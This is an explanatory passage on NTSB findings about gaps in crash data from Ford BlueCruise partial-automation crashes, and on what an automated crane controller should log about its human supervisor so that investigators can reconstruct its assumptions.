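The NTSB could not establish why the San Antonio module had failed. Ford suggested that it had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash, so the car still had some electricity. Investigators knew about the two earlier alerts only because the car had been randomly selected for the monitoring programme.

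Even the working recorders omitted useful details. In Philadelphia, the car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module did not log whether the driver received it. Investigators also needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read the data. The NTSB says that without that help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the other crash about a month later, from the NTSB. Its telematics did not report whether the airbags had deployed. Such gaps in reporting also distort national figures. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to the federal regulator, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars mostly report crashes automatically, so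 the difference is poor evidence of which system is safer.

The NTSB wants the regulator, NHTSA, to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also wants their recorders to log whether the automation was available, when it was on, when the driver tried to turn it on and it did not start, which alerts it gave and which systems had faults. The NTSB had asked for similar data in 2017. NHTSA has since extended the general crash record from 5 to 20 seconds, but it did not add automation data, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding it. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

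The NTSB's list is a minimum, and recording only what is on it might not reveal a wrong operator model. In Philadelphia, the monitor had no fault, and it gave no alert in the last 26 seconds because it rated the driver attentive. A recorder that kept only alerts and faults would have missed both that rating and the photograph that led investigators to question it.

### What to log about the operator

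A log of the operator model should let somebody reconstruct what the controller assumed about the operator at each moment, and why. For the crane, it would include:

- the supervisor's status, including "unknown", with the software's confidence in it
- the readings behind that status, with the time of measurement as well as the time of arrival
- the software version and the limits in force, such as the 60-second expiry
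- each request or alert, and whether the console displayed it
- each answer, with the exact action it covered, who gave it, and when it expired or the supervisor withdrew it
- who held authority, and when a transfer began and ended
- what the crane did next, and which rule allowed it
- whether each sensor was off, faulty, or working and detecting nothing

The last item matters because all three can look the same afterwards. The Ford's airbag module recorded separately that emergency braking was enabled and that the car had not requested it, so investigators could tell that the driver had not switched it off.

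Five seconds would be far too short for this log. In San Antonio, the first of the two alerts came 29 seconds before the crash, and the crane's supervisor had been away for ten minutes. A text log needs little storage, since an entry of 100 bytes every second takes up less than 9 megabytes a day. The crane should save entries continuously on a device with its own power supply, and all the equipment should use the same clock. Investigators should be able to read the log without the manufacturer's help.

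Designers can then compare the log with their assumptions about, for example, how often supervisors answer within 30 seconds. But the log repeats the controller's mistakes, so the firm needs an independent check, such as sending someone to look at the desk at random times. If the log showed "present" on 200 of these visits and the desk was empty on 30 of them, that status would be wrong 15 per cent of the time, three times the error rate that the crane's 95 per cent threshold allows.
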